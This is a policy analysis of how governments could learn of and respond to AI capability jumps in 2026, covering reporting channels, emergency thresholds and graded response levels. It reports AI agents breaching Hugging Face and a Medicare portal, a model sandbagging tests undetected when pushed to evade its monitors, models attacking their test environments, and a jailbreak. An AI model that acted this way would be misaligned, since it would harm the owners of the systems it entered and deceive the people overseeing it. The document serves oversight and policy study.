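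The companies took the first public steps. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and published its report on the breach alongside outside investigations. Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley opened a Senate inquiry into OpenAI about eight weeks after the disclosure. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, was also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, but an official confirmed this only on 30 September, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). That inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, according to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026), so the breach cannot have prompted it.

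Congress had several AI bills before it, but none had majority support. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes one that would make large developers publish how they handle catastrophic risks, another that would have the Energy Department test advanced models, and a third that would require a "kill switch". Republican leaders doubted that any would reach a vote before the November elections. On 14 September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. The next day House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the companies could police themselves, and that he and Trump were summoning the companies' leaders to the White House.

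On 29 September, 75 days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). No court can enforce the accord. The breach was only one of its causes. By then OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had probed government websites, and Amodei had publicly called for slower progress.

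### The responses compared

| | Mythos Preview | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 7 April, announcement | 9 June, launch | 16 July, disclosure |
| First known official contact about the danger | Before day 0 with AI companies; day 0 with banks | Day 3 with Anthropic | About eight weeks, Senate inquiry |
| First binding act | Day 56, order to federal agencies | Day 3, export-control letter | None known by day 75 |
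| Settled policy | Voluntary framework due on day 116 | Controls end on day 21, with no general rule | Day 75, voluntary accord |

Officials moved fastest against Fable 5, although Anthropic knew of no harmful result from the jailbreak, and slowest after the breach, which had already done harm. The means available to them explain the difference better than the harm does. In June, Lutnick was dealing with a product on sale and a company that could switch it off, and he had a power he was willing to stretch. A letter about exports is much less useful against agents that escape from a test inside the developer's own company, and the attack was over by the time anyone knew whose agents they were.

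Officials also moved fast when they dealt with one company at a time. They told bankers about a risk in a day and ordered Anthropic to stop in three. Measures covering every developer took at least eight weeks, just as the White House's promises and order had taken months in 2023. Neither the 2026 order nor the accord put a binding duty on developers.

### Two readings of the Fable order

The Fable order shows that a state can act within days. Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday, and by Friday night the government had taken one of the world's most capable models away from hundreds of millions of people. The order required no new law, agency or vote in Congress.

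The three days overstate how fast the government can act, though. Officials had known of the launch in advance and had helped test the safeguards, and the NSA had wanted export controls before the model came out. The administration was also already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. In another case, officials might start without that preparation. The order also worked because Anthropic obeyed it at once, despite disagreeing with it. A company that went to court first might have gained time, since lawyers disagree about whether giving someone access to a model counts as an export. If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, copies would have been beyond the government's control by Friday.

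Critics see the same events as a warning, because the government acted before it understood what it was dealing with. Officials needed to know whether the jailbreak gave an attacker anything that older models did not, and they could have found out by running Amazon's prompts on those models. Anthropic had already made a first comparison of this kind when it published its statement on Friday night. The test takes hours, and officials could have run it in the time they spent arguing with the company.

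The case for acting first is that one narrow jailbreak may be a sign of a wider one that nobody has found yet, and a comparison with older models cannot rule that out. Taking a model offline is reversible, whereas a successful attack on a bank or a hospital may not be. On that view, a false alarm is acceptable if it is short. This one lasted 18 days, during which the firms using Mythos 5 to find holes in their own software also lost access, at least until 26 June. A pause of two or three days, with a named body to run agreed tests and a date for the result, would have given most of the protection with far less disruption.

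Anthropic wrote afterwards that governments have "no agreed-upon standard for when to act" on a jailbreak. It began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to score each jailbreak by how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's account of the evidence is right, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first criterion. Such a scale would have given both sides something to test in June, though the developers writing it have an interest in a high threshold for intervention.

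The warning is the better supported of the two readings. In June, officials stopped a model easily but struggled to show why it should stop and when it could restart. The order has also changed how companies will regard the voluntary framework. Ten days after Trump signed a text disclaiming any licensing of new models, his Commerce Secretary imposed a licence on two of them under a different law. S&P Global reports that when a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler answered that companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal".

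## How would a government find out?

Officials learned of the Fable 5 jailbreak in June 2026 when Amazon's chief executive mentioned it on a call about something else. The table lists the more regular channels. The two American laws in it are both state laws. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Congress has passed no similar law, so the federal government depends on what companies agree to show it.

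| Channel | What the government receives | How soon | Does it cover models used only inside the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements with CAISI and UK AISI | Access to a model | No legal deadline, usually before release | Only if the company offers |
| Executive Order 14409 | Access to a model with advanced cyber abilities | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get it | Only if the company offers |
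| SB 53, incidents | Report of a "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes |
| SB 53, internal use | Summary of assessed catastrophic risks | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Yes |
| RAISE Act | Report of a safety incident | 72 hours after the developer learns of it | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Notice that a model has passed a threshold of training computation | Two weeks after it does, or after the developer knows it will | Only if meant for the EU market |
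| EU code of practice | Report of a serious incident | 2 to 15 days after the developer becomes aware, depending on the harm | Mostly not |
| Whistleblowers | Whatever an employee knows | No deadline | Yes |
| Foreign intelligence | Whatever agencies can collect | No deadline | Sometimes |
| Public tests | Scores | Usually after release | Rarely |

### Voluntary access

The body that is now CAISI signed its first testing agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic, which gave it access to their major new models before and after public release. UK AISI has similar arrangements. Testers with access to a model can check the developer's claims themselves, but the company chooses which version to hand over and when. Not every company has taken part. In June 2026, OpenAI, Google and others were submitting their latest models for federal review, while the White House was still pressing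 Meta to join (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*).

Executive Order 14409 adds a second voluntary channel. According to the text in the Federal Register, the director of the NSA decides which models are "covered frontier models" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the head of CISA and others. A developer can ask whether a model still under development qualifies for the 30 days of early access.

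This channel has three gaps. The NSA's test measures only cyber ability, so the ability to help someone make a pathogen would not qualify a model. The developer has to come forward first, because the NSA cannot designate a model it doesn't know about. And officials count the 30 days back from the model's release to trusted partners (selected firms that get it early), so a company could use a trained model internally for months before the period begins.

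Outsiders cannot tell how well the arrangement works. A White House official confirmed in early August that the framework was ready but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with other governments. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that the tests may have to stay classified but proposes a public threshold alongside them, such as a level of computing power or automated hacking ability, much as encryption export rules used published key lengths for decades. Without a public threshold, a developer outside the talks may not know that it has a model the government would want to see.

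Until Trump revoked it, Executive Order 14110 required developers of the largest models to report their test results to the Commerce Department. The Congressional Research Service notes that some tasks in the 2026 order resemble those in the old one, but the new order does not restore the reporting requirement.

### What the laws make developers report

SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. They have to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. The law recognises four kinds:

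- theft, alteration or leakage of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

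Only the fourth can occur without anyone being harmed. The Hugging Face break-in would count only under the fourth, if it counts at all. A company that discovers a dangerous new ability in an orderly test has no incident to report.

New York's law largely follows California's but gives developers 72 hours to report instead of 15 days. Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

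One EU reporting duty applies even without an incident. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model's training passing 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. The Commission can therefore find out about a model during training, but it learns how large the model is and little about what it can do.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the largest models to report serious incidents to the Commission. But the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the Act defines a "serious incident" only for AI systems, the products built around a model, and not for models. It is therefore unclear what these developers must report. Developers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the Act, though Meta declined to. The code is more precise and gives signatories 2 days to report serious disruption of critical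 infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

### The internal-deployment gap

Anthropic had Mythos Preview for at least five weeks before announcing it in April 2026, going by dates from its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on the company, cites a post in which he wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June. The company was in touch with national security agencies during those weeks, but no federal rule required it to be.

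Of the laws in the table, SB 53 does the most to address this. It requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The default interval is three months, which is long. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about 68% between summaries. Developers can also propose a different schedule, and they write the assessments themselves.

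The EU's AI Act applies mainly to models on the European market. A recital to the Act leaves out a developer's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes, does not need it to provide a product or service to others, and does not affect people's rights by using it. A model used only to help build the next one could meet these conditions.

### Employees, spies and public tests

Employees can report on internal models at any time, even if no legally defined incident has occurred. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Other employees have less consistent protection. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes critical information about frontier capabilities as "siloed in private companies". It proposes a secure reporting line to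 a body such as CAISI for staff who see a company break its safety promises or threaten national security. It cites an open letter in which current and former employees argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal acts, while many AI risks involve nothing illegal.

Whistleblowing is also unpredictable, and tighter security may make it rarer. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. The restrictions make the models harder to steal, but probably also reduce the number of employees who could notice a problem.

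Foreign developers don't have to report to American or British officials, except where state law or a market's rules may require it of companies that operate there, so agencies have to rely on intercepted messages, human sources and indirect signs such as chip purchases. Those signs can mislead. The Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, but none had shipped by then, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Meanwhile, Chinese developers could rent restricted chips in data centres abroad, a loophole that the department addressed only on 16 November. Anyone, including CAISI, can test an open-weight model directly, but only after its developer has published it.

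Public tests are the easiest source for officials to use but among the slowest, since Epoch AI and METR mostly measure models that companies have already released. Officials can use the scores to see that progress is speeding up, but not to learn what a company finished training last week.

### How long notice took in 2026

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it would have grown by about 60% in that time.

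OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to discover the event, depending on when in August it found out, and another 10 to 40 days to tell the Australian government. A reporting deadline can shorten only the second delay, because the reporting period starts when the developer discovers the event. With a 72-hour rule, Australia would still have waited 47 to 77 days. Under the California and New York laws, the report also goes to a state office, not to the Australian government.

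OpenAI traced the Hugging Face breach much faster, identifying its own agents as the likely source nine days after the attack began and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. This was probably in large part because Hugging Face noticed the break-in and announced it, so OpenAI knew what to look for. The company did not identify the intrusion while it was happening in either case.

Attribution, or establishing who is behind an event, is harder with AI agents than with human hackers. Investigators need to know which model was running, who started it, and whether anyone told it to do what it did. The victim usually sees only commands arriving from rented machines. A cloud provider can connect those machines to a customer's account, and the developer can compare the times of the commands with its records of what its models were doing. The developer therefore often has both the best evidence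 and the most to lose. If the agent runs on a downloaded open-weight model, the developer may have no records of its activity.

Until investigators have those records, the same evidence could point to a foreign state, a criminal, a careless customer or a test that went wrong. Each requires a different response, and a government that guesses wrongly might blame another country for an attack carried out by an American company's software.

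### When the first sign looks like an outage

In November 2026 American officials had to decide whether a series of outages was an attack. Microsoft's email failed on Thursday the 12th. The next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights nationwide for about four and a half hours, the longest halt since 11 September 2001, according to *Tech outage wave reaches US government, Trump says all is 'fine'* (2026). United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase had failures on Monday, followed by Apple and the NSA's internal network on Tuesday.

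Senior officials ruled out an attack as the common cause within a week, before they could fully explain the most serious outage. The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026) reports that on 18 November Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told a House committee that these were separate outages caused by maintenance and technical changes. Investigators of the most serious one, which stopped flights, focused on a router that a contractor had installed in Arkansas, after which a government communications system received around 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026) reports that they had not yet established why the router had this effect.

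Some experts were less sure. Herbert Lin of Stanford University told the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026) that a common agent behind all the failures seemed very unlikely, but he could not rule it out. T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company, called pure coincidence "statistically improbable" and suspected a shared supplier or update. A CISA official, however, said his team had compared the week with the previous 52 and found outages up only "a little bit", according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026).

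The two statistical claims concern different things. CISA's count covers outages across the internet, so half a dozen very large ones would barely change the total. Marlin's claim is about large failures at critical institutions, and testing it requires knowing how often those happen in a normal week. Neither man gave that figure. News coverage makes the comparison harder, because after a nationwide flight stoppage reporters treat a bank's software fault as part of a pattern.

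Outages can also share a cause that isn't an attack. Clayton attributed the NSA's trouble to patches for a flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and said that someone had found the flaw with AI the month before, though The Vanguard USA cites a report that it remained unknown whether AI had found it. Unnamed sources told reporters that most of the other outages also seemed to come from hurried patching with AI. Senator Mark Warner argued that AI finds weaknesses in huge numbers of systems at once, and that their owners then have to repair them all in a hurry. If that is right, better AI caused some of the disruption without any AI system carrying out an attack.

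Officials who ask only whether they are under attack would miss this. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested that companies warn customers before large patches, though he did not want to press them. If the government also received those warnings, investigators could check an outage against a list of planned changes on its first day. A match would be evidence against an attack, but a sabotaged update would also match, so they would still have to examine the update.

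### Proposals for earlier warning

The most detailed proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, predates most of these events. It would have developers report dangerous capabilities as well as incidents, so that warnings could come before any harm. For example, a company that found its model could break into simulated computer systems would tell a federal clearinghouse, which would pass the report to a working group under the responsible agency, in this case CISA. The group would verify the report and arrange for infrastructure operators to use the same model to find and patch their weaknesses. Threats that could kill hundreds or thousands of people would go to the president and the National Security Council.

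The federation expected 100 to 1,000 reports a year, mostly from five to ten companies, and an initial budget of $8 million. That works out to between $8,000 and $80,000 a report, much less than a single nationwide flight stoppage costs but too little for the clearinghouse to run long tests of its own. Reporting would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A fixed threshold misses smaller models that become dangerous, and one report per model would miss abilities that a company adds after training. The proposal acknowledges the second problem and leaves continuous monitoring for later.

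The federation's choice of host also looks weaker now. It picked the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control arm, partly because the bureau was already receiving reports under Executive Order 14110. That order is no longer in force, and in June 2026 the bureau's controls took Fable 5 offline, so a company might now hesitate to report bad news to it. CAISI, which the federation listed as an alternative under its earlier name, is not a regulator, and developers already let it test their models.

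Congress is working on narrower measures. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. The disclosure and audit requirements would apply directly to internal deployment. Her Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes, but Democrats take control of both chambers in January. According to De Mooy, the AI Incident Reporting Act would make the Commerce Department notify congressional leaders after it receives a report of a serious incident. That would spread news within the government but would not by itself help the department learn of incidents sooner.

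Another approach is to put observers inside the companies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who are supposed to have the same access as employees. Outside assessment can reveal things that no incident report would. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic let METR in from October, and within weeks METR published a finding that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. But the blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says the evaluators are not getting the full access that employees have, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

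Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the White House accord of September sends auditors' findings to a committee of the company's own board. For a government to benefit, evaluators would need permission to call officials directly and a named office to call. Amodei's proposed legislation goes further. Mathur reports that it would require risk assessments before training or internal deployment, require testing by the government or licensed outsiders, and let regulators block a model. Of the proposals here, it would do the most to close the internal-deployment gap, but no legislature has adopted it.

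On 30 November Anthropic also pledged to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the abilities of later ones. Amodei recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days. Such a wait limits how far research can get ahead of oversight, and could give officials time to test a model before it contributes to its successor. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company can verify the pause, and that Anthropic itself decides which work is exempt as safety research.

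A 14-day wait would help a government only if it found out on the first day. Anthropic could discover an incident on day 1 and lawfully report it to California's emergency office on day 15, after the wait had ended. A 60-day wait would leave more time, though the White House took 56 days to issue its order after Mythos Preview.

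## When should a capability jump count as an emergency?

A capability jump should count as an emergency if waiting for ordinary procedures would probably allow serious harm that quicker action could prevent. A dangerous model may not meet this test if it is held in a secure data centre, while a weaker one may if thousands of criminals have just downloaded it. Whether the law lets officials declare an emergency is a separate question.

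### What officials could measure

Test results are usually the first evidence of a capability jump, because a developer can test a model before anyone outside the company has it, but they can overstate the danger. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the score may be inflated because Astra may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different one and used that.

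Test results can also understate a danger. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when researchers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could underperform on tests without the monitors noticing. Whether a jump counts as an emergency also depends on which test is used. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by the security firm Irregular, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, up from 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the hardest group. A trigger based on that group would not have gone off, even though one based on ExploitBench would have.

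To judge a failure of safeguards, officials would measure how many attempts a user needs to get past them and what that user gains over older tools. A refusal rate alone can understate the risk. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in one set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a nearly 60% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI adds other layers of protection, so the true figure will differ. A jailbreak can also look worse than it is if it unlocks only what older models already do, as Anthropic said of the one in Fable 5.

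Actual harm is hard to dispute, but it comes late. Officials would count deaths, injuries, costs and interrupted services, and would need to decide how much harm counts as an emergency. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars. California's SB 53 sets a far lower threshold. Officials can misjudge the cause of harm, as they nearly did with the outages of November 2026. They can also misjudge the danger from the size of the harm, since the cost of one agent's escape is a poor guide to what the next might do.

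The rate of progress matters when attackers gain an ability faster than defenders can prepare for it. OpenAI's framework treats self-improvement as critical if AI produces a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and sustains that pace for several months. About three generations would pass in the first three months, so a government that waited for this sign would be late. It could instead estimate whether open-weight models will catch up before hospitals or power companies can repair their systems. If the models will take four months to catch up and the repairs will take six, defenders won't be ready in time, even if progress is steady. Both figures are estimates, though, and an error of two months in either could change the answer.

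Developers' forecasts can give officials an earlier signal. The EU's code of practice calls for developers to define at least one level of risk that no current model has reached and to estimate when their models will pass it (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2026). Officials can use these estimates to schedule their preparations, though the estimates may be wrong.

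### Degrees of loss of control

Loss of control is harder to measure because people define it differently. The definition in a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal covers an AI system that operates beyond its intended scope, which could include a coding assistant that edits the wrong file. Other definitions require a catastrophic risk, or no clear way to regain control. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) warns that without a usable definition, officials may raise the alarm over minor events and miss the early signs of serious ones.

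Their report, for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, places events on two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard the event is to stop. The report then distinguishes three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. It falls below the level of economic damage at which US agencies treat an event as national.
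- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage or suffering. People can contain it, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe and permanent as an event can be, such as human extinction.

The researchers intend the boundaries to be approximate. On these definitions, the Hugging Face breach was probably a Deviation. Only Bounded loss of control is much use as a trigger for emergency action, because a Deviation rarely requires it and Strict loss of control leaves nobody able to respond.

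Officials may not know at first how persistent an event is, because they learn this only by trying to stop it. They could check whether a shutdown command works, how many copies of the system are running, and whether it regains access after losing it. If the system goes quiet, it may have stopped, or it may be running somewhere they have not looked. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should start an emergency response, and no consensus on the best warning signs.

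### How OpenAI's "Critical" threshold works

Developers' capability thresholds are "if-then commitments" to take a certain step if a model can do a certain thing. OpenAI's framework has two levels for hacking. A model reaches the High level if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing such a model.

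A model reaches the Critical level in OpenAI's framework if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Such a model is dangerous even before release, so OpenAI requires safeguards during development. The company must "halt further development" until it has specified what those safeguards must achieve.

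OpenAI first runs automated tests, using scores chosen in advance to suggest when a model may have reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the results and can ask for deeper study by experts. It then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's top management, which decides. The framework calls for "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, so the scores alone do not determine the decision.

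Choosing the threshold scores is partly guesswork. One of OpenAI's biology tests asks a model to predict how mutations change a protein. OpenAI says the threshold was difficult to set and that it chose 0.60 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored 0.40. The definitions are also open to interpretation, since the Critical level requires success against "many" systems but gives no number. An online critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls the High cyber threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high, and points out that AI could greatly strengthen human hackers before it automates their work.

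### What a government should have done about Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) bases this conclusion on several days of internal tests and expert assessments. The company paused work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, and promised to work with government agencies to test the model. It also voluntarily told the White House that it would delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The administration had briefed some companies that week on its own framework for reviewing models, but had not defined how much national risk would justify action.

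The evidence on 7 August was preliminary and came from the developer, so it justified finding out more but not restricting anyone. A government should have asked for the test results that day, sent its own testers, and named an official to decide within two weeks. It should also have checked how OpenAI was protecting the model's weights, since a thief could have used an unreleased model without its safeguards. CISA could have asked major software suppliers to have repair teams ready.

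The government also had reason to examine OpenAI's new controls before 28 August, when the company resumed its largest training run, for future versions of Astra. OpenAI itself set the conditions for restarting and decided that it had met them.

On 1 September, when the evidence was much stronger, OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI had tested the model on 20 serious flaws that became public too recently to have been in its training data. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on these and also used two previously unknown flaws. In other tests, with experts supervising but not guiding it, Astra broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system.

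The release was two days away, so the government should have had its own results by this point. It could then have used those two days to agree with OpenAI on which defenders would get the strongest cyber functions first, how quickly the company would report a jailbreak, and what finding would make it withdraw the model. OpenAI planned to limit the most advanced functions to a small group of testers at first.

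When the restricted release began on 3 September, the right response was to keep testing and be ready to intervene. OpenAI had built a trap to see whether models would attack the systems around a test instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of runs, and Astra in none. On 9 September, however, OpenAI amended its system card to say that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

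Judging by what OpenAI published, Astra was not an emergency on any of the three dates. It had a dangerous ability, but OpenAI controlled access to it and knew of no failure that had given attackers access. If someone had stolen the weights, or found a jailbreak that restored the full cyber functions, Astra would have become an emergency within hours.

### Fixed triggers or case-by-case judgement?

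Besides saving time, a fixed trigger can settle in advance what happens when nobody is sure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes one that the company uses for its own agents. If the monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In most governments, uncertainty leads to further meetings instead of a pause.

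However, a fixed trigger covers only what its writers foresaw. Developers may train models to score just below it, and a test becomes useless once every new model passes. OpenAI has retired two of the tests it used for the High cyber level for that reason. Officials who rely on judgement can take account of surprises, but they can also talk themselves out of acting.

OpenAI's framework committed it to halting development, but the company paused only the Astra work that fell short of its new controls. Whether this kept the commitment depends on whether "cannot rule out" counts as reaching the threshold and whether the new controls count as the missing standard, and OpenAI made both judgements itself. It had also expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but was still rewriting it on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging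 Face* (2026).

Another problem for a government that borrows developers' thresholds is that they differ. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that while OpenAI was slowing down in August, Anthropic said its most capable models would need no pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. In February, Anthropic had dropped an earlier commitment to pause, arguing that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while others continued. OpenAI's framework also lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them, though it must say so publicly and remain more protective than the rival.

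Mengesha and colleagues add that nobody has a reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed a published threshold. They compare this with climate negotiations, where disagreement over thresholds has blocked joint action. A company facing a costly restriction has a strong incentive to dispute the test, and a government that has to resolve the dispute before acting may never act.

The objection is a good reason not to make every response depend on one agreed threshold. In the same researchers' pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules they tried. Governments could do both before settling where the threshold lies. But when the team counted only measures that would stop a crisis outright, the top-ranked measure was containing a model's deployment, which a developer is most likely to contest.

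For contested measures, a government can choose triggers that are easy to verify, such as a developer's statement that it cannot rule out that its model has crossed a threshold, or an agent's escape from a test environment. It can also decide in advance what happens during a dispute. For example, a short pause could take effect at once and lapse unless government testers confirm the danger.

### How many alarms would be false?

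How much evidence officials need depends on what they plan to do with it. Suppose that acting costs $1 million and averts a $100 million loss if the danger is real. The expected benefit is $100 million times the probability of danger, so acting is worthwhile if that probability is above 1%. In general, acting is worthwhile when the probability of danger exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss averted.

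Now suppose that 5% of suspicious cases are real emergencies, and that a test catches 80% of these but also wrongly flags 10% of the others. In 1,000 cases:

| | Real emergency | No emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test raises the alarm | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Test stays silent | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms are right, or about 30%. This is far above the 1% threshold, so officials should take the cheap step after every alarm, even though most are false. They should take it even when the test raises no alarm, because 10 of those 865 cases, or 1.2%, are real. The step therefore belongs in everyday preparation and needs no trigger.

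One alarm is enough to justify a measure that costs 20 units, which needs a probability above 20%, but not one that costs 50, which needs a probability above 50%. A second alarm from an equally accurate test would raise the probability to 77%, but only if the two tests made their errors independently. Tests by two agencies that rely on the same contaminated benchmark, or on the same developer's data, effectively count as one.

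These figures are invented, and nobody knows what share of capability jumps are real emergencies. If the share were 1%, an alarm would be right only 7% of the time; if it were 20%, an alarm would be right 67% of the time. The calculation also assumes that acting averts the whole loss, and it ignores the effect of false alarms on trust, which makes frequent disruptive interventions worse than the calculation suggests. Weak evidence can therefore justify minor, reversible steps, but not disruptive or permanent ones.

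### Graded levels and standing down

A single emergency threshold would leave officials with no options between no response and a full one. Graded responses already exist elsewhere, including for cyber incidents in the United States. Zhang and colleagues describe Chinese guidelines that sort AI security incidents into four levels of severity. They also describe a voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory with "yellow lines", which call for more protection and oversight, and "red lines", which can lead to limits on development or release.

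The four levels below apply the same idea to capability jumps. The time limits are suggestions that a government would need to test in exercises.

| Level | Evidence needed | Main steps | Condition for ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | A developer cannot rule out a dangerous ability, or an insider makes a credible report | Obtain test results, send testers, check security of the weights | Testers find no danger, or 14 days pass without new evidence |
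| Alert | Government testers confirm the ability | Give defenders early access, warn infrastructure operators, call in experts | Operators have repaired the most important systems |
| Restriction | A safeguard fails, or someone steals the weights, on a model with a confirmed dangerous ability | Pause the affected function for 72 hours; extend only on a second, independent finding | The safeguard passes an agreed test, or officials do not renew the pause |
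| Emergency | Serious harm is under way, or people cannot readily stop an AI system | Shut down models or computers, use emergency powers | Investigators have accounted for every known copy, and a set period passes without a recurrence |

Astra would have been at Watch on 7 August and at Alert by 1 September. Officials can skip levels, and a Bounded loss of control would go straight to Emergency.

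A model that can break into a browser in September can still do so in December, so officials have to base the decision to end an emergency on a change in circumstances, such as a safeguard that now works or software that suppliers have repaired. A restriction should also end once a comparable open-weight model is public, since limiting one company's product then protects very few people.

At the three lower levels, measures should lapse unless officials renew them, so that anyone who wants to extend them has to produce evidence. In an Emergency, containment should stay in place until officials lift it, because an AI system that seems inactive may still have copies running. In both cases, someone other than the developer should check that the developer has met the conditions. Restrictions can end in stages, as they did at OpenAI, where staff reviewed paused research one workload at a time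 and restarted what met the new requirements.

After each alarm, officials should record whether it was right. Over several years, those records would give them a better estimate of how often alarms are right, and they could adjust the evidence needed at each level to match.

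## What could a government lawfully do within days?

Suppose an AI company tells its government that a model it has trained but not released can break into well-defended power grids without human help. The weights are secure and nobody has been harmed. The government wants the company to stop using the model for two weeks while experts check the claim.

In the United States, no federal statute clearly lets an official order that pause. Officials could demand the test results, keep foreigners away from the model and make federal agencies repair their own systems, but they would need the company's agreement to pause. A British minister could perhaps order the pause, and Chinese officials almost certainly could. The European Commission probably could not order it until the company offered the model to customers. The table sets out the main powers.

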